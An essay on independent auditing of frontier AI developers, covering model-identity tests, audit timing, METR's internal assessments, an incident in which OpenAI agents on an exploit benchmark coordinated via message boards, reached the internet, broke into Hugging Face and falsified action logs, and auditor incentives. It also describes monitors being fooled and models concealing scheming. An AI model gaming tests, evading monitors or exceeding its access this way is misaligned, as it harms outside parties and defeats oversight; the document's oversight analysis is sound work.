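Scheduled audits are better at detecting slow changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found the cause only after it released GPT-5.4 the following March. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, it had rewarded metaphors involving these creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit had spread to the model's other answers. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so it acquired the habit too. This habit did little harm, but a more serious one could pass from one model to the next in the same way. An auditor could have plotted the rise from two or three audits,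 but only if they had thought to count uses of the word.

All these faults came to light because people noticed them and complained. If a model became slightly more willing to help poisoners, they would have no reason to complain, and everyone else might never notice, so the fault could last for years. This is therefore the kind of fault that a scheduled audit has the best chance of catching and that is least likely to appear in a list of known cases.

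### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can at least check whether the model now answering customers is the one that passed the audit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that needs only black-box access.

The auditor first collects answers from a reference, which may be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. In the main experiments this meant 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers to each. The auditor then collects as many answers from the service under test. For any two answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which they have the same token, and calculates

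distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To test whether chance could explain this, the software repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new piles and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

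In simulations, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test caught nearly every substitution of one model for another, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models. It was much less likely to detect a mild loss of numerical precision.

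Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model to other software. All offered versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the provider had substituted another model. Each check cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

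*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly checks cost about $146 a year for each endpoint. At a 5 per cent threshold, they would also raise about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. The paper instead proposes sending just the letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply, which shift slightly with almost any change to the weights. Hourly checks then cost 14 cents a year, and in tests on small models the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

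The group monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. To avoid false alarms, it counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Two providers did not reply to the group's questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details. The method needs word probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints on a large marketplace returned.

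In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model from its answers alone. They look for prompts where the model may start its answer with either of two almost equally likely words, even at the setting that should always give the most likely one. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found lasting changes on eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one.

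Sensitive tests also pick up changes that don't matter. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that samples 800 short answers every few hours. In trials it detected new models, quantization and new serving software at the next sample, but needed 18 samples to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. When it flagged the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every sample set off an alarm, too many for an auditor to investigate each one.

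*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can fool these checks by recognising the test prompts and answering those with the correct model, or by randomly mixing answers from two models. Secure hardware could prove which model is running, but the provider would have to install it. A provider can also help by sharing the random numbers it used to choose each word. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can then predict nearly every word the provider should have produced. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method detects heavy quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

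Even when a provider hasn't cheated, a pass supports only a narrow conclusion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify that the provider is serving the right model. A model with the signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues would also pass, because an auditor couldn't find any of the answers it changes. Testing an API also can't reveal changes in a product built on top of it, such as Claude Code.

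### Calendar, trigger or continuous watch

How often to audit depends on which faults the auditor most wants to catch. The audit costs below are based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for their lowest assurance level.

| Approach | Cost | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | $300,000 to $600,000 a year | About nine months | Short-lived faults; models released in between |
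| Audit of every new model | $9 million to $18 million a year at Google's recent pace | None if the release waits for the result | Changes without a new model; new methods of misuse |
| Continuous identity checks | From 14 cents to about $146 a year per endpoint | Hours to days | Whether a change is dangerous; changes outside the API |
| Continuous review of real use | Depends on volume and on the grader | Hours to weeks | Abilities nobody has used yet; harms the grader doesn't look for |

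Auditing every new model looks unrealistic at the pace of releases in late 2026. Google's models came out about 12 days apart, and even a basic audit takes a few weeks, so auditors would always be working on several at once. Repeat audits should take less work than the first, because auditors can reuse their tests, but the developer would still have to hold each release until the audit was finished.

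A more practical rule is to audit again only after an important change, such as a large gain in ability, a powerful new tool or the removal of a safeguard. Neon scored only one point above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, which on its own would hardly justify a full audit. But small gains add up, so the auditor should compare each new model with the last one that had a full audit. Suppose a five-point rise triggers an audit and ten successive models each gain one point. The fifth model would then trigger an audit, whereas none would if each were compared only with the one before it.

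Ability scores would not have triggered an audit of the flattering GPT-4o update either. OpenAI had expected it to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it beforehand. The company has since concluded that no launch is small, and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good. A trigger also fails if the developer doesn't know it has changed anything important. For example, a routine adjustment to how Anthropic's servers shared their work made its routing fault much worse.

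Continuous monitoring can fill some of this gap. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, and after the 2026 faults it promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system instructions. Anthropic runs these tests itself, so outsiders still have to take its word for the results. An outside auditor could run the cheap identity checks independently and investigate when one flags a possible change, which is how Chauvin's group suggests using them. Reviewing real conversations is harder for an outsider. Even Anthropic's engineers had trouble investigating the 2025 complaints, because the company's privacy rules limit which conversations they can read.

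Calendar audits remain useful as a backstop because they happen whether or not anyone has noticed a change. But a developer who knows the date can prepare for it. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a random day each year, which raises the average wait for the next audit only from six months to seven.

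## What audits of whole companies have found

An audit tied to a product launch can miss harm from a developer's own use of a model. Apollo Research expected the most advanced AI systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, because companies gain so much from having them do their research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

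The danger also depends on the people and software around a model. Suppose two companies use the same model to write code. At one, a program reads everything the model writes and alerts staff who can stop it. At the other, such a program reads only customers' traffic. A test of the model would give the same result at both companies, but the second is much less likely to notice a misbehaving agent. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking all frontier developers to let outsiders assess how they train, deploy and oversee their models, as well as any significant incidents.

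Some evidence exists only while a model is in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. A tendency to scheme might show up midway through training but be hidden by the end because the model has learned to conceal it. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and read a log of the developer's decisions. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains it on nicer examples. Doing this once is reasonable, but doing it twenty times may just teach the model to write reassuring reasoning. An auditor would see the repeated retraining in the log but might not detect it by testing the finished model.

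Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen a real case emerge. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. But the assessments can run alongside training, which removes the common objection that outside testing delays the release.

### Four companies in one month

METR has carried out the most extensive examination of AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each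 on which confidential facts could be made public, and published the joint report on 19 May.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

An agent's "means" are the harmful things it is able to do. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* draws its evidence on means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Where results were easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

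To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published model documentation, private company reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which is sensible because models often recognise tests.

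A model's opportunity to misbehave depends on the company's safeguards. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, which a model that has to think in writing cannot do. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes, they would have raised an alarm almost immediately.

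METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which Wiblin notes was true at all four companies. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

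The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold anyone firmly to account. Any company could leave partway through without the public learning of it. If the companies with the worst monitoring had left, the report would have covered only the better ones, and readers would have had no reason to suspect it. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened.

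Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected these choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

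A customer or regulator learns that monitoring varied in quality, but not which companies monitored poorly. This limits the value of the findings as early warning. Each company also received a private report, so the people best placed to act may have known more than the public.

### Checking what a company writes about itself

A cheaper method is for the company to argue that its models are safe and an outsider to check the argument. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the redactions would keep from the public.

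The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR first examined a version of Anthropic's report from 11 February 2026, and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating research and development. It again published two versions, the second of which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. Companies seldom rewrite a published safety argument while an outsider is reviewing it, but Anthropic did so twice in three months.

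*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, was less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change any of the review's conclusions after Anthropic commented on it.

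A review of this kind can find a weak argument, but it seldom finds a fact that the company doesn't know. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Someone who read only the company's reports during those months could not have learned of the gap. An auditor who regularly sent forbidden requests to all of Anthropic's services might have found it much sooner.

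### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

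The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program and aimed to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's files. But OpenAI's version of the program did not perform the check they were trying to get past.

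Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose much earlier in development and that no test of a finished model could have caught it. The facts mostly support this. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit triggered by a launch would never have tested it. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but the version that customers get is much better protected. OpenAI later found that the rate at which models tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

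However, an auditor might have noticed how readily Sol agents cheated together by giving groups of them impossible tasks and letting them see one another's work. Outsiders already had access to Sol by 26 June, the date of METR's pre-release evaluation. Vaid's experiments later found the same tendency in another GPT-5.6 model. But nobody had much reason to design such a test in June unless they had heard what was happening inside OpenAI.

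### An audit after the fact

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days on site. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

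The investigation was originally planned to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in this set, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader one. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

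The investigators tested whether the evidence was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on a company for records could use this check if two sets of records describe the same events.

The additional visits also corrected misunderstandings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would have been wrong about who was coordinating the work.

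The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and took part anyway. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions, which auditors usually treat as neutral evidence. The falsifications found were small, obvious trials aimed at the scoring program and not at people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

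Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large part of the data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so a summary might not mention that the agent had acted maliciously.

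Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but would have required OpenAI to show confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers might have been a reasonable compromise, at least to check a sample.

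OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' first message boards, in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators say they felt some pressure, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, but they stand by their conclusions.

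The investigation therefore gave a detailed account of what the agents did, but almost no explanation of why the company failed to stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had stressed beforehand that the review would be brief and would not look for root causes. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the company's part in events.

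### What METR had foreseen

In its May report, METR correctly warned of the general danger. It found that agents given hard tasks would overstep their limits to complete them, and in July agents given impossible tasks did so on a scale nobody had seen before. METR also wrote that things would get worse within months, and the attack on Hugging Face began 53 days after the report came out.

But the incident differed somewhat from what METR had described. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, even if much of what they did was unauthorised. They were trying to get a better score rather than gain independence. METR had led people to expect stealth, but the agents left tens of thousands of messages on one of OpenAI's own servers and still went largely unnoticed.

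METR's reassurance that agents could not survive a determined attempt to shut them down also held up, with the large reservation that investigators must know what they are looking for. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders began removing the agents' accounts and closing their message boards within hours. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, apart from one version that they found later. But OpenAI had already investigated once, on 5 July, and repaired the damaged service. It then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

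OpenAI could not have learned from METR's public report where to look, because the report did not single out any company as weak or any kind of work as a likely place for problems. The assessment also could not have covered the prototype behind most of the attack, because it ended in mid-March and OpenAI began the relevant training in May and June. METR took two months to publish the report, and the agents started leaving one another notes a week before it appeared.

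### What OpenAI knew, and when

The signs inside OpenAI were much more specific. The table draws on the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left messages for one another on an internal service during training | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
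| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | On-call staff followed up an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover and repaired the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Made the connection on 20 July |

The observation in late May came about 46 days before the attack, the June alert 14 days before, and the July crash about six days before. Any of these would have left enough time to stop a test. But although the on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp eight days later that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault.

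OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public post says they "should have".

### Would a regular audit have connected the signs?

Timing alone makes it doubtful that an audit would have given warning before the attack. Suppose an outside team spends a month at the company every quarter, and each visit ends on a random day. The chance that a visit ends in the 46 days between the late-May observation and the attack is about 50 per cent (46 ÷ 91). With one visit a year, it is about 13 per cent. METR's next assessment was not due until late 2026. The auditors would also have had to warn people immediately, because a report published two months after the visit would have come out after the attack.

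Auditors would also have needed the right kind of access. METR's spring assessment relied partly on what the companies told it. If an auditor had asked OpenAI's security leaders in early July whether agents were secretly communicating, they could honestly have said they knew of nothing important. Only someone who read the on-call records, or talked to the research team that had seen the message board in May, could have connected the two. Apollo has since started a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, which might give outsiders that kind of access.

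Even then, the auditor would have had to recognise these signs among many others. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), an OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that people had warned OpenAI about its training approach. The three signs that mattered are easy to pick out in hindsight, but OpenAI's on-call staff saw one of the clearest at the time, understood much of what it meant and let the test continue.

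An outside auditor, who would not have needed the test results urgently, might still have judged differently. A second report of the same forbidden behaviour a month after the first is a reason for concern even if each seems minor. The training records could have strengthened the case. When OpenAI searched them after the incident, it found that both unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Two or three measurements during the run might have revealed the trend, which supports Apollo's case for examining training. But OpenAI found the trend with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, which an auditor in June would not have had.

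Simply checking which AI activities are monitored looks more promising. OpenAI had software that read models' reasoning and flagged misbehaviour. It ran this software on much of its training and most internal coding work, but not on the ExploitGym tests. An auditor could have discovered this by asking for a list of everything agents were doing inside the company and checking which activities had a monitor. The auditor would not have needed a theory about message boards or Hugging Face, and the check would have worked in March as well as in July if the gap already existed in March. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says the first claim an auditor should test is that monitors cover all internal uses of AI.

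OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the monitoring in use by late August could reflect lessons from the incident. A day is enough only if whoever receives the alert stops the agents, and in June the on-call staff had two weeks to act. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

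## Who sets the scope, pays the auditor and controls the report

OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face investigation and could remove details from the report. Companies often have this kind of control because most AI audits are voluntary and the company owns nearly everything the auditor needs to see. As a result, even a skilled and honest auditor may produce a misleading report, and readers may not notice.

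### How each power can bias an audit

A company that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a clean report, even if nobody lies. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the company picks an auditor at random, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting a clean report. If it can hear all five auditors' first impressions before it signs a contract, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one who misses the flaw (1 − 0.8⁵).

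A fee gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, and the prospect of renewal strengthens that reason. An auditor who earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years risks $2 million by writing a report that ends the relationship. A non-profit that takes no fee has a milder form of the same problem, because it can't do its work unless the developer gives it access again. METR said its need for good relations affected what it published about the four companies it assessed in spring.

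A company that sets the questions can steer an audit away from the work it is least sure of. The report may then be accurate about everything it covers and still give readers too good an impression of the company. If the company sets the dates, it can tidy up before the auditors arrive or schedule the audit to end before a troublesome new model is introduced.

A veto over publication distorts what the public knows about the whole industry. Suppose ten companies each commission an audit, the auditors find problems at five of them, and four of those five suppress their reports. The public sees six reports, only one of them bad, and concludes that one company in six has a problem when the true figure is one in two. Redaction at the company's request usually leaves the conclusions in place but removes some of the evidence, so readers have to trust the auditor much as they would otherwise have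 had to trust the company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such powers matter comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the most polluting plants have to hire a private auditor who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire somebody else the next time.

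*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system, in which plants chose their own auditors. In the other, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings had been accurate.

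Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, which would move a plant from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to lose from accurate reporting. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as a general rule.

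The experiment showed that auditors who had been filing false reports could do honest work once they no longer depended on the plants for their income and knew that somebody might check their work. It tested the reforms together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors mostly had the means to find the truth but chose not to report it. An honest AI auditor may still miss a hidden objective, because nobody knows a reliable way to find one. Paying that auditor from a central pool would remove an incentive to ignore problems, but it would not make the auditor any better at finding hidden objectives.

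Back-checks also work best when a second person can easily obtain the right answer, as an engineer can by measuring a chimney again. For AI, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, or regrade a fifth of the transcripts, which would catch carelessness and invented results. A judgement that a company's monitoring is adequate is harder to back-check, because two competent teams might disagree in good faith or both overlook the same gap.

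Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had many firms that could take a smoke sample, but only a handful of organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside, and they have different specialities. If a group that studies biological weapons were randomly assigned to inspect a company's agent monitoring, the audit would be more independent but probably worse. A regulator could still choose at random among three or four qualified organisations for each kind of work.

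The plants could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could punish them based on the findings. A frontier developer can usually decline, so making voluntary audits much stricter might lead to fewer of them. Central funding looks easier to copy than the other reforms, because it needs only an agreement among the developers, or a levy, and a body other than the developers to distribute the money.

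### Paying auditors for catches or for care

Central funding leaves open what the fund should reward. One obvious answer is to make auditors adversaries of the company by paying them a bounty for each unsafe practice they expose. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines this idea with a game-theoretic model. In the model, developers racing to build better AI either take precautions or skip them, and private auditors either invest in thorough inspection or do the minimum. Both groups gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

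Bounties can fail in this model because developers learn which auditors are thorough and take precautions only when a thorough auditor is watching. Neither kind of auditor then catches anyone or earns bounties, but lax auditors spend less, so lax auditing spreads.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays auditors every time except when it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A thorough auditor now keeps the fee even when there is nothing to catch. To put this in simple terms, let *F* be the fee, *c* the extra cost of a thorough audit and *r* the chance that a miss later comes to light. With developers who adapt to their auditor, the thorough auditor earns *F* − *c* and the lax one earns *F* × (1 − *r*) on average. Thoroughness pays when

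*r* × *F* > *c*

If the fee is $500,000 and thoroughness costs an extra $200,000, misses have to come to light more than 40 per cent of the time to justify the extra work financially. That might be realistic for a crude jailbreak, which users tend to find soon after release, but not for a latent failure that might stay hidden for years. If only 5 per cent of those misses came to light, the fee would have to exceed $4 million to justify the same work. The auditor's incentive to be thorough is therefore weakest for the failures where early warning would be most valuable, unless someone regularly plants known flaws or repeats audits to find out what auditors missed.

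An adversarial scheme also gives auditors who are paid per finding a reason to report trivial ones, a drawback the model doesn't include. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. That would rule out bounties and perhaps vigilant incentives, although the Forum is mainly concerned with evaluators who might be paid for favorable findings.

### What the companies promised in September

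Embedding evaluators within a company could change who holds these powers. In September, Amodei pledged to give a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

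Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation GovAI. The study takes "employee-like" access to mean the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to a senior alignment researcher. Under that standard, evaluators get any information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

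The Forum's letter followed on 18 September and set five minimum conditions. Companies should choose evaluators that they don't own, govern or do other significant business with. They should host several such evaluators and let them disagree in public. They should limit redactions to essential interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and let evaluators speak directly to the board. Evaluators should have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data that belongs to customers or other third parties.

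Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, focuses on what evaluators should do once they are inside a developer. Apollo wants them to try to verify or falsify each of the developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A single counterexample can disprove a claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use", but checking a list of claims can miss a danger that none of them covers.

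### The terms in autumn

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks) as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest public terms.

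| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring systems; talks with researchers | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
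| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, with no veto | Two reports; limits on what employees say | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results about internal-only models |

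The details of the Anthropic arrangement come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), except for the absence of a veto, which Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

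#### Who sets the questions

Apollo's pilot follows its own principles fairly closely. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor who tested the third claim in early July with access to the ExploitGym logs might have found the agents' message board. Whether Apollo sees equivalent logs today depends on which records OpenAI counts as internal use.

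OpenAI chose the starting point for METR's work, the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample intermediate versions of the model, training transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. This run seems a sensible place to begin, since unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would test the company's monitors.

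Goodfire, by contrast, will help monitor and debug training, and OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit, so it is generous to count it as one of four independent assessments.

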